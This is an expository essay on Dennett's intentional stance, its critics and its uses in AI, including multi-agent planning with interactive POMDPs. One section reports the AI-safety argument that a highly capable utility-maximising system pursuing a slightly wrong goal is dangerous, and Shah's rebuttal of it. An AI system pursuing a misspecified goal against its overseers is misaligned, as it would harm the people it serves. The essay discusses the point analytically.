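# The intentional stance in AI: modelling other agents as rational utility maximisers or as mechanisms

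## What does it mean to treat something as a rational agent or as a mechanism?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor attributes beliefs and desires to it, works out what it would make sense for it to do, and expects it to do that. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named this strategy and distinguished it from two others, which ignore beliefs and desires and base predictions on how a thing works or what it is made of. People switch between these strategies all day. A driver expects the cyclist ahead to swerve round a pothole because the cyclist can see it and doesn't want to fall, and expects the traffic light to change because traffic lights work that way.

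A self-driving car or a household robot has to anticipate people and other programs, so its engineers must decide how it should model them. One kind of model gives an agent beliefs and preferences and assumes it chooses rationally. The other kind treats the agent as a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and predicts its behaviour from what it has received or done so far. A model that assumes rational choice goes wrong when the agent is confused or acting from habit, and a mechanism fitted to past behaviour can go wrong as soon as circumstances change.

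### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move.

The most laborious way to predict a machine's reply is the *physical stance*, which means establishing the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett granted that this would work in principle but thought it hopeless in practice, because there would be too many variables to calculate. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict, without any chess theory, that a flooded computer will not answer.

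The *design stance* predicts behaviour from a thing's design, without working through the physics. A player who knows the program can work out its reply by following its instructions by hand, assuming that every part does its job. The parts may be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates strategies. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the more familiar example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This takes less effort than working through the physics, but the prediction holds only while the thing works as designed. Predicting what the clock would do if it were filled with liquid helium would require physics again.

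By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their own designers to follow in this way. A player could still predict their moves by taking the *intentional stance*, which means working out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess and what the machine can know of the position, and expecting the machine to make it. This assumes not only that the machine works as designed but also that the design is good. Dennett regarded the choice between stances as practical, with no right or wrong about it. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

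Dennett looked to a thing's origins to justify the assumption that it is well designed. Engineers try to make chess programs that play well. Natural selection does something similar for animals, so a traveller who found unfamiliar creatures on another planet could predict their behaviour by working out what they need, what threatens them and what they can sense.

### How an intentional prediction runs

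*True Believers* gives four steps for predicting an object's behaviour. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the predictor concludes that the object will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

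The prediction depends mostly on which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, and Dennett explained how to work these out. By default, the predictor assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, for example, we would doubt his claim that he didn't know it was loaded. This default credits people with slightly too much, because they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs, each of which needs its own explanation. The explanation usually consists of true beliefs. Someone might believe a false rumour because he rightly believes that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones meant no deceit. For desires, the predictor starts with a short list of basics such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes to be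 a means to them.

If a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at another hole, we can predict that it will go toward the cheese, even without data on how mice behave in mazes. Dennett pointed out that even this prediction credits the mouse with some logic, since it has to get from "there is a cat on the left" to "better not go left". Without assuming that much rationality, we couldn't predict anything from a list of the mouse's beliefs.

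Beliefs and desires are hard to infer from behaviour because behaviour depends on both. If a man stands under a tree, we can infer that he thinks it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. And when a prediction fails, people usually keep assuming that the person is rational and revise something else, deciding that he can't have heard or must want something different. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs and desires was empty because it could accommodate any data. Dennett replied that attributing beliefs and desires can produce predictions that could turn out false. For example, he predicted that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. This prediction assumes only that they know the answer and want to get it right.

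Dennett conceded to Skinner that an explanation in terms of beliefs takes the system's intelligence for granted, so it can't explain that intelligence. He called this taking out a loan, which the theorist has to repay by finding the mechanism. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the mouse will do next.

### A strategy that can succeed or fail

If something is an agent whenever we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one, then everything might count as an agent. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because describing it this way gives us no new predictions. We already knew what it would do and chose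 the beliefs and desires to fit.

It is harder to decide whether a thermostat has beliefs. It makes some sense to say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, and Dennett was willing, half-seriously, to allow it about half a dozen beliefs. But the same device with different connections could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. If it could also see shivering occupants, use some knowledge of geography and buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer other situations, and there would be more reason to say that its states are about this room and this boiler. Dennett saw no point in the progression from thermostats to human beings at which real belief begins.

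The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict people as easily as engineers predict thermostats. The Martians see clouds of particles where humans see stockbrokers, and they can compute closing share prices days ahead without ever needing the intentional stance. If such Martians are possible, people may be believers only in the eyes of observers who can't do the physics.

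Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a regularity in the world. They could predict the exact movements of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet not see that countless other movements, made by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He then imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what happens after a woman answers the telephone and says, "You're coming home early, and bringing the boss to dinner? Pick up some wine." The human predicts that within the hour a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by charting every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success with so little information looks to him like magic.

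So the observer can choose whether to take the stance, but not whether it works. Its success doesn't show that the broker's brain contains anything structured like the belief the human ascribes to him. Dennett thought the pattern in behaviour was established beyond doubt, but that a matching pattern inside the head was only a plausible hypothesis that might be false.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used data compression to explain how such a pattern can be real even though no one behaves with perfect regularity. He printed six rectangles of 900 dots, all made by a program that drew five black bars and then added random errors in different amounts. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean one takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and list the few exceptions. The worst rectangle has so many errors that listing the exceptions uses up the whole saving.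 On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found it.

Two different patterns can both be real in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones predicts from a simple pattern of bars and allows for many errors. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some of what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because his quicker calculations let him place more bets. Which pattern to use depends on how much errors matter and how much computation the predictor can do. An engineer choosing a model of human beings for a robot has to weigh the same two things.

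In the last example in this argument, the observer knows all the physics. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a single rule determines each cell's next state from the number of its eight neighbours that are on. Anyone who applies the rule can predict this world perfectly. Its patterns can also form a working computer, which one estimate puts at about ten trillion cells for a version that copies itself, and that computer could play chess. An observer who recognises the chess computer can predict its future by working out White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand generations. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray debris wrecks the machine, but it takes far less computation, even for someone who knows every law the grid obeys.

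### Rationality with numbers

Dennett's recipe contains no arithmetic. A machine that has to predict other agents usually needs some, and AI researchers take it from decision theory. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, and an *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action for which that sum is highest, given its beliefs. *Bayes' rule* governs how those beliefs should change with evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

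P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of H after seeing E equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of E if H is true and divided by the overall probability of E.

Suppose the mouse's cheese lies beyond a hole where a cat may be waiting. Reaching the cheese safely has a utility of 10 for the mouse, meeting the cat −100 and staying put 0. If the mouse gives the cat a probability of 0.2, running has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so a maximiser stays put. The mouse then sniffs and smells no cat. If this happens 10% of the time when a cat is there and 90% of the time when there is none, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a cat to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.027. Running now has an expected utility of about 9.7 − 2.7 = 7, so the maximiser runs. If it had smelled a cat, the probability would have risen to about 0.69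 and it would have stayed.

The mouse's policy is therefore to run in clean air and otherwise stay. A toy on wheels with a scent detector wired to its motor could have the same policy, and an observer who saw only these two situations could not tell which was the maximiser and which the mechanism. If the cheese is replaced with a crumb worth 1, running in clean air has an expected utility of about −1.7, so the maximiser stays while the toy still runs. Dennett used a similar thought experiment against Skinner. A mouse is trained to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and then the bar is moved an inch further away. A law linking the stimulus to bodily movements predicts that the mouse will jab at empty air, whereas anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food and can see the bar expects it to take a fifth step.

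Different combinations of belief and desire can also produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart from that behaviour alone. A mouse that stays put may value the cheese at 10 and think a cat fairly likely, with probability 0.2. Or it may think a cat unlikely, with probability 0.05, and value the cheese at only 4, which makes running worth 3.8 − 5 = −1.2.

A maximiser must meet much stricter conditions than the rational agent of the intentional stance. It needs a probability for every state that matters and a utility for every outcome, it updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and it never picks the second-best action. In Dennett's *True Believers*, the predictor starts from the ideal of perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate, and the system need only be sensible enough to reach the conclusions that bear on its present predicament. Of the many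 legal moves in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and the stance is useful for ruling out the rest even when it cannot identify the move the opponent will play. If the opponent plays the third-best move, the model of a perfect maximiser of winning chances is wrong, but the looser prediction that the opponent would play one of the half-dozen still holds.

In 1971 Dennett used more demanding wording, referring to optimal design. But even then, he had the computer's opponent start by assuming it was highly rational and lower that estimate wherever its play revealed flaws. Dennett and his critics have long disputed how far the estimate can be lowered before the stance loses its content. He classed game theory and economics as intentional theories, and thought they predict well to the extent that people come close to the ideal player or trader. On this view, expected-utility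 maximisation is one precise and demanding form of intentional model. Evidence that people don't maximise expected utility counts against that form, but doesn't settle whether a looser one would have predicted their behaviour.

### From philosophy to AI

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of AI, separated two questions that are often confused, whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His example of a thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He thought ascribing these beliefs was legitimate but unnecessary for anyone studying thermostats.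 He also preferred the most economical set of beliefs that accounts for what a thing does, which leaves stones with none and rules out Dennett's lectern for a different reason from Dennett's.

His own central heating shows both the use and the limits of this way of talking. When it was too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. The language of belief had organised the search, but the cause was a stuck valve.

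McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs apply even to a program whose full text is available. We may be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. He argued that machines will need to ascribe beliefs too. For example, a program that plans trips will have to treat travel agents and airline computers as knowing things. He also imagined robots living inside the Game of Life, twelve years before Dennett imagined a chess player there. These robots know the physics of their world and its starting state, but any simulation they run lags behind events. No general method of prediction could solve this problem, because a robot could use the method to predict its own action and then do the opposite. McCarthy claimed that to compete or cooperate, a robot would have to assume that the others will act in ways they believe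 will achieve their goals, though he admitted that he had no idea how to prove this.

Allen Newell, another of the field's founders, brought the idea into computer science. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the program, and can work at one level while knowing little about those below it. In *The Knowledge Level*, an address published as a journal article in 1982, Newell (1980) proposed one more level above the program. At this level, one describes a system only by its knowledge and goals, and predicts its behaviour by a principle of rationality. According to a summary of the paper, the principle is that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. This principle involves no probabilities or utilities, so it is closer to Dennett's loose rationality than to utility maximisation.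 Newell presented the level as something that exists in computer systems and that AI researchers already relied on, whereas Dennett began from a strategy that an observer adopts.

Treating a machine as a rational agent or as a mechanism doesn't require a view on whether it has a mind. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) complained that researchers kept conflating four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what robots will do. People explain Donald Duck's behaviour by his anger, for example, without believing that a drawing is angry. Dennett's stance raises the last of the four questions, and Thellman and Ziemke found that hardly anyone had collected evidence on it. They recommended borrowing the false-belief test from developmental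 psychology, in which the observer knows that an object has moved but the agent does not. To predict where the agent will look for the object, the observer must take account of the agent's mistaken belief.

Some later AI work uses terms that are easily confused with Dennett's. Researchers on multi-agent planning, who cite him, sort models of other agents into two kinds. An *intentional model* attributes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, while a *sub-intentional model* predicts its actions from its history or inputs without any of these. "Sub-intentional" is not one of Dennett's three stances. The term covers predictions from design and from physics, as well as simple statistics that assume neither a function nor a physical law, such as a count of how often an opponent has opened with a given move. Dennett came closest to describing this statistical kind of prediction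 when he discussed people whose behaviour cannot be predicted from the intentional stance. He wrote that once others have gathered enough evidence about such a person's patterns of response, they may be able to use "a species of design stance".

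## Can the intentional stance describe agents that make mistakes?

Dennett's account has drawn two opposite objections. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that it requires more rationality than people have, so it can't describe someone who makes an arithmetic mistake or forgets something he knows. Other critics have worried that it requires almost none, because you can write a utility function that is maximised by anything a system does, even lying still. Answering one objection can make the other worse, because allowing for more mistakes lets more things count as rational agents, while allowing for fewer excludes more people.

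### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, started from Dennett's definition, under which a system has exactly the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Such a system never contradicts itself and believes everything that follows from its beliefs. People fall short of this all the time, yet they plainly have beliefs and desires, which we often cite to explain their mistakes. Stich concluded that the beliefs Dennett defined are not the ones we attribute to each other. Dennett had proposed replacing the everyday concept with his improved one, which he said would keep everything worth caring about. Stich replied that anyone who did so would be unable to describe human error.

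Every day we explain mistakes in ways that make no sense for an ideally rational system. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he slipped while calculating the setting by hand, or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. Desires raise a similar problem. Smith buys a chocolate bar at the checkout even though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. Brown collects spiders, which he doesn't find pretty, and spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada heat, though it is hard to see why he *ought* to want it.

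Stich also rejected Dennett's claim that people doubt someone's rationality only as a last resort, at least for familiar mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

Stich's objection applied to psychology as well as everyday talk. Psychologists had begun to catalogue predictable errors in human reasoning, and described nearly all of them in terms of what people believe and infer. Dennett had written that intentional explanation puts the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". If so, Stich argued, replacing the everyday concepts with Dennett's would make this research incoherent.

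### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, also from 1981. He defended rationality as a default assumption but denied that being rational meant believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. He said that once somebody pointed out the error, we would expect the boy to look surprised, perhaps blush, and hand over the two cents. We expect this because we think he believed he had given the right change and doesn't want to cheat. But beliefs and desires can't explain the slip itself. Dennett said that to explain it, we have to drop to a lower level and look at how the boy does arithmetic.

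On this reply, the intentional stance can predict only some of what an agent does. The customer can use it to predict what will happen when he complains, but not which sums the boy will get wrong. Dennett accepted that people predict lapses in practice, as when a spectator says that a chess player will forget about a knight once the queen moves. He regarded such predictions as loose generalisations about human frailty, and thought that giving them rigorous support would turn them into predictions from the design or physical stance.

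Predicting a mistake can require both the design stance and the intentional stance, as an invented case shows. Suppose a child always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever comes first. If lemonade costs 12 cents, he gives the correct 13 cents change from a quarter, but from a half-dollar he gives 42 cents instead of 38. The rule about digits describes a faulty procedure, so it belongs to the design stance. But to predict what he will hand over, we also need the intentional stance, because we have to assume that he wants to give the right change and believes his answer.

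A model can keep beliefs and desires while departing from rationality in a regular way, for example by having someone consistently overrate the chance of good news, so a predictor doesn't have to choose between a rational agent and a mechanism. Such a model makes definite predictions, whereas we can't predict what someone will do next just from being told he is irrational. Dennett's reply shows that we need to assume rationality to make sense of much of what the boy does, but not that we have to explain his errors without psychology.

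### Against ideals

Dennett also appealed to natural selection as a reason to expect creatures to be rational. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about food, but it may do very well where food is varied and plentiful. Ways of reasoning that usually give the right answer can also be invalid, and people readily apply them too widely. Dennett could have defined "rational" as whatever selection favours, which would make evolved creatures rational by definition, except when they malfunction. But then a predictor would have to study an animal's physiology, habitat and history to discover what it ought to believe, which is the work the intentional stance was supposed to save us.

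Stich found a better defence in Dennett's writings and called it the soft line. Theorists would describe a range of imperfect agents, each with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and test by experiment which one best predicts a particular person or species. Dennett had considered something like this in 1971 and worried that any limit on error would be arbitrary. He compared setting one to adding a rule to chess that allows up to *k* illegal moves in a game. He was later more receptive and granted that people learn generalisations about each other from experience, though he insisted that these rest on a framework of rationality. The chess comparison works better against a definition of belief than against a method of prediction, because someone who wants to know which inferences ten-year-olds make can test them without setting a permitted number of errors.

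Stich wanted to drop the ideal of perfect rationality altogether. He thought we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, and he illustrated this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning. He has an excellent defence, because nobody could have known about the entailment until a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem six months later. Otto had to memorise a list of instructions, one of which was to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. He could not excuse himself by saying that he had memorised the list, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew, so both fall short of perfect rationality.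 But we can imagine making Oscar's mistake and not Otto's, so we look for a hidden motive in Otto's case.

Comparing others with ourselves explains well why familiar mistakes don't puzzle us. But the results depend on who is making the comparison, and Stich accepted that intentional explanation wouldn't work for exotic creatures. If a robot never makes mistakes in arithmetic, comparing the boy with itself will give it no reason to expect the wrong change, so its designers would have to supply a model of human weaknesses.

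Stich also doubted that anyone could say what a creature should believe. For example, it is unclear whether a frog should believe, when a fly passes, that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there, or whether Descartes should have believed his own theory of vortices. Decision theory doesn't help with these questions, because it specifies what an agent should do given its probabilities and utilities, but not where most of them should come from.

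### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, proposed a standard of rationality between perfect rationality and none. He began with a scene from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find out where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. The trick works because the opponent wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. Cherniak thought that any account of belief has to allow for successful predictions like this one, and he compared three accounts.

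The most permissive account is that people believe exactly those statements that they would affirm. It doesn't require them to draw any conclusions or act on their beliefs, apart from saying yes or no, so Holmes would have no reason to expect anyone to run. At the other extreme, ideal rationality requires an agent to do everything that would serve its desires according to its beliefs. No human can do this, because human memory and time are limited. No agent with finite time and memory could even infer all the consequences of its beliefs, since there are infinitely many. If Holmes required ideal rationality, he would have to conclude from a single careless act that his opponent had no beliefs at all.

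Cherniak concluded by elimination that we must be using a minimal condition, under which an agent attempts "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. The same applies to inferences. Suppose we say a man believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains and that he is standing below it. He doesn't want to drown. If he never draws conclusions like "the dam will break", even when his life depends on them, he doesn't really have those beliefs. The inferences must also be useful. Someone who starts with *p* and only ever derives "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", reasons validly but has no beliefs either.

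Cherniak saw that it is too weak to require only that an agent do some of the things appropriate to its beliefs and desires, because a creature that behaves at random will eventually do some of the things appropriate to any set of beliefs. So he added that an agent must also not do too many things that are inappropriate to its beliefs and desires.

The lemonade seller easily passes this test, since he takes the money, pours the drink and tries to give change. Cherniak's standard therefore answers Stich's worry about whether people who make mistakes can have beliefs. It does so without following Dennett's advice, which Cherniak criticised, that anyone explaining actual behaviour should "cease talking of belief and descend to the design stance". The standard is less useful for prediction. To expect his opponent to run, Holmes has to know that the opponent will make this particular inference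 at this moment, not just that people make some of the appropriate inferences. Cherniak offered only necessary conditions for having beliefs, and a working model would also need facts about which inferences people find easy and which they tend to miss.

### A utility function for anything

Cherniak's safeguard against random behaviour has no counterpart in expected-utility theory if the observer can choose the utility function after seeing the behaviour. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 essay on AI safety, gave a simple construction. Take any policy at all, and let *h* stand for a history, meaning everything that has happened up to a given moment, including the system's own actions. Then define

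U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible. Over 100 steps it earns 100, while a system that departs from the policy once earns at most 99. The policy therefore maximises this utility function, whatever the policy is.

A robot that only twitches left, then left again, then right perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each of these twitches in turn and 0 for anything else. A rock that lies still likewise perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for lying still.

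Shah was responding to a line of reasoning about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that breaks the rules of expected-utility theory is following a strategy that it could improve on at no cost. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink he likes better. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and three pennies fewer. The reasoning then goes as follows:

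1. A system much more intelligent than people would remove any incoherence that people could notice.
2. People should therefore model it as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. Expected-utility maximisers pursue goals, and a powerful system that pursues even a slightly wrong goal is dangerous.

Shah agreed that such a system would look coherent to us, but he objected to the step from maximising utility to pursuing goals, because the twitching robot maximises utility without pursuing any goal. He argued that intelligence and coherence don't by themselves make a system goal-directed, so it might be possible to build an AI system that people could model as a maximiser but that lacked the dangers of a goal-directed one. He did not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless or will lack goals. People may well build systems that pursue goals, which Shah treated as a separate argument.

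The construction doesn't make expected-utility theory empty in general. Shah assumed that the observer knows the whole policy and that each action has one known result. Most of the theory's axioms concern choices between gambles, so without probabilities little remains except the requirement that preferences don't run in circles. An observer can always satisfy that requirement by ranking whatever history the system produced above the alternatives. The tea drinker also satisfies it if we say that he prefers histories in which he trades in circles.

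The 2021 AI Impacts essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* objected that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent to fit its behaviour. If the tea drinker really cares about drinks and money, he is wasting money by his own standards and has a reason to change. AI Impacts expected advanced AI to become more coherent until further improvement wasn't worth the effort. The argument applies only to systems that already care about something, so it doesn't show that the twitching robot has goals. It also assumes that what a system really prefers is a fact separate from the best description of its behaviour.

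### When is an intentional description worth having?

Dennett's stance requires the predictor to work out what a system ought to want before predicting what it will do. This is stricter than defining a rational agent as anything that maximises some utility function, which would make the stance apply to everything, including the lectern he had tried to exclude. Shah constructs his utility function in the reverse order, by inferring what the system wants from what it does.

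In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted that every object maximises some utility function, since we can always assign 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. But he argued that if it is a *good idea* for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful. To write down its utility function, you first have to write down its policy and then add that following the policy earns 1, so the utility description is slightly longer than a list of what the robot does. If you have seen only its first three twitches, you can't use the function you build from them to predict the fourth.

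This robot also differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. A robot with that goal might guard its power supply or repair a broken motor, which a robot that merely twitches would not do. We could predict both behaviours from a short statement of the goal before either happened.

An intentional description has to be more than short. It has to improve on the best rival that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. "It wants to lie still" is short and fits everything the rock has done, but "it lies still" is shorter and fits just as well. If somebody rolls the rock down a hill, physics also predicts where it will go, while a desire to lie still would lead us to expect the rock to resist, or at least try to stop.

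The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a similar test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He held that concepts such as belief and desire are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The stockbroker's order passes because the many different movements that could have placed it share little except their purpose. Bennett thought that Dennett had explained this advantage better than anyone, but that Dennett ended up attributing beliefs to thermostats because he hadn't made it a condition of using the stance. Bennett saw a real analogy between thermostats and thinking animals, but he didn't think it justified talking about what a thermostat thinks and wants.

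A description can also be shorter than the observed behaviour and still fail in new situations. The toy with a scent detector matched the mouse only until the cheese became a crumb. A low error rate so far doesn't show that the pattern will continue, so the observer needs some other reason to expect it to, such as evidence from varied tests or knowledge of how the system works. Simplicity helps even less when the observer also wants to know what people value, because an observer who relies on a simple account of their behaviour may mistake their errors for their wishes.

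### Does agency depend on the observer?

How useful an intentional description is depends partly on what the observer knows. The idea that a frozen laptop is being stubborn is less useful to a programmer who understands why it froze than to its owner. Some writers on AI conclude that a system is an agent only relative to an observer whose best available model of it includes goals and beliefs. On this view, there is no further question of whether an AI system is "really" an agent. Dennett's position was less relative, since he thought the pattern in behaviour that the intentional stance picks out was there whether or not anyone looked for it.

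To show that the pattern need not match anything inside the system, Dennett imagined two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. One, Ruth, has internal processes that closely copy Mary's. The other, Sally, produces the same actions through quite different computations. Dennett held that we can attribute all of Mary's beliefs to both robots, because doing so predicts their actions equally well. He argued similarly about people, using the example of a murder in Trafalgar Square. The killer, the detective who arrests him and two newspaper readers in different countries all believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, but their experiences have so little in common that it is hard to imagine an internal state they all share.

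Stich disagreed. He took beliefs to be internal states that help to cause behaviour, so scientists could discover that people have no beliefs. The four people in the murder story need only be in states similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. Dennett had conceded that we would revise our view of some apparent people if we found out that Martians were controlling them remotely. Stich pointed out that the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as before, so on Dennett's definition they should still count as believers. He inferred that our ordinary concept of belief, at least where moral responsibility is concerned, involves more than success in prediction. He admitted that he had little argument for this beyond the intuition, which Dennett seemed to share.

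The two sides could agree about everything the puppets do and still disagree about whether the puppets believe anything. Someone who only wants to predict what the puppets will do can often leave that question open, but can't always ignore the mechanism. Dennett noted that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's, even though the same beliefs and desires predict what both will do.

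## How does a planning agent hold both kinds of model at once?

A planning agent can keep several models of another agent, some that attribute beliefs and desires to it (intentional models) and some that don't (sub-intentional models). It gives each model a probability and revises the probabilities as it makes observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, showed how an agent can do this while planning its own actions. Their framework, the *interactive POMDP*, formally defines the distinction between the two kinds of model.

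### Planning with a tiger behind a door

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single agent that has to act without seeing the true state of the world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation, and the reward function R gives the value of each action in each state. The agent's belief b is a probability for every state. When it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

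b′(s′) = β O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the earlier states s, and β scales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent first predicts how its action will change the world, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the prediction based on what it observed. Solving a POMDP means finding the best action for every belief the agent might have, allowing for what it could learn on later turns.

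The standard example is the tiger game. One of two doors hides a prize and the other a tiger. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the prize and loses 100 for opening the one with the tiger. On each turn it can open a door or lose 1 point to listen, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If it has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still scores −6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the average score for opening the right-hand door to about 6.7.

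In the two-player version, a second agent faces the same doors and has its own imperfect hearing. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door for the next turn, which makes all earlier growls useless. Each agent therefore needs to know whether the other has opened a door. An agent that listens hears either a creak from one of the doors or silence, and this correctly indicates which door, if any, the other agent opened 90% of the time.

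### Putting the other agent into the state

In an interactive POMDP, a planning agent i has beliefs about pairs, each made up of a physical state and a model of another agent j. One pair might be "the tiger is on the left, and j is a rational agent who thinks it is on the right". These pairs are called interactive states, and the set of them is S × M, where S contains the physical states and M the possible models of j.

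Every model in M has the same three parts: j's observation history so far, a function that maps such histories to probabilities for j's next action, and a rule for what j can observe. Intentional and sub-intentional models differ in how they specify the function.

An intentional model consists of a belief and a *frame*. The frame contains everything else that bears on a rational choice: j's possible actions and observations, how it thinks the world works, how good its senses are, its rewards, and how far ahead it plans. Only the belief changes during the game. To predict j's action, i solves j's planning problem and divides all the probability equally among the actions with the highest expected value. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cited Dennett for this approach, but their j is a perfect expected-utility maximiser, which Dennett's stance doesn't require.

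The simplest sub-intentional model is the *no-information model*, which gives each of j's actions the same probability. In *fictitious play*, i assumes that j chooses its actions in fixed but unknown proportions, and estimates them by counting j's past actions. If i starts with an imaginary count of one for each of the three actions and then sees j listen three times, it estimates a 4/6 chance that j will listen next and a 1/6 chance for each door.

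Neither of these models depends on what j has heard, but a *finite-state controller* can. This is a small machine whose nodes each give probabilities for j's actions. Each new observation moves the machine to another node. Five nodes are enough for a sensible player of the tiger game. The player listens in the starting node, moves one node along for each growl from the left and one node back for each growl from the right, and opens a door when it is two nodes from the start.

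This controller could make the same choices as a rational agent in the original game but not if the payoffs changed, just as the toy matched the mouse only until the cheese became a crumb.

### Updating beliefs about the world and the other agent

When i takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ, its new belief in a state s′ and a model m′ is

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) P(aⱼ | m) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) P(m′ | m, aⱼ, oⱼ)

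Here the sum runs over all earlier states s and models m, all actions aⱼ that j might have taken and all observations oⱼ that j might have made. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each model, i works out how likely j was to take each action.
2. It predicts how the two actions together changed the world.
3. It gives more weight to the possibilities that better explain what it has just observed.
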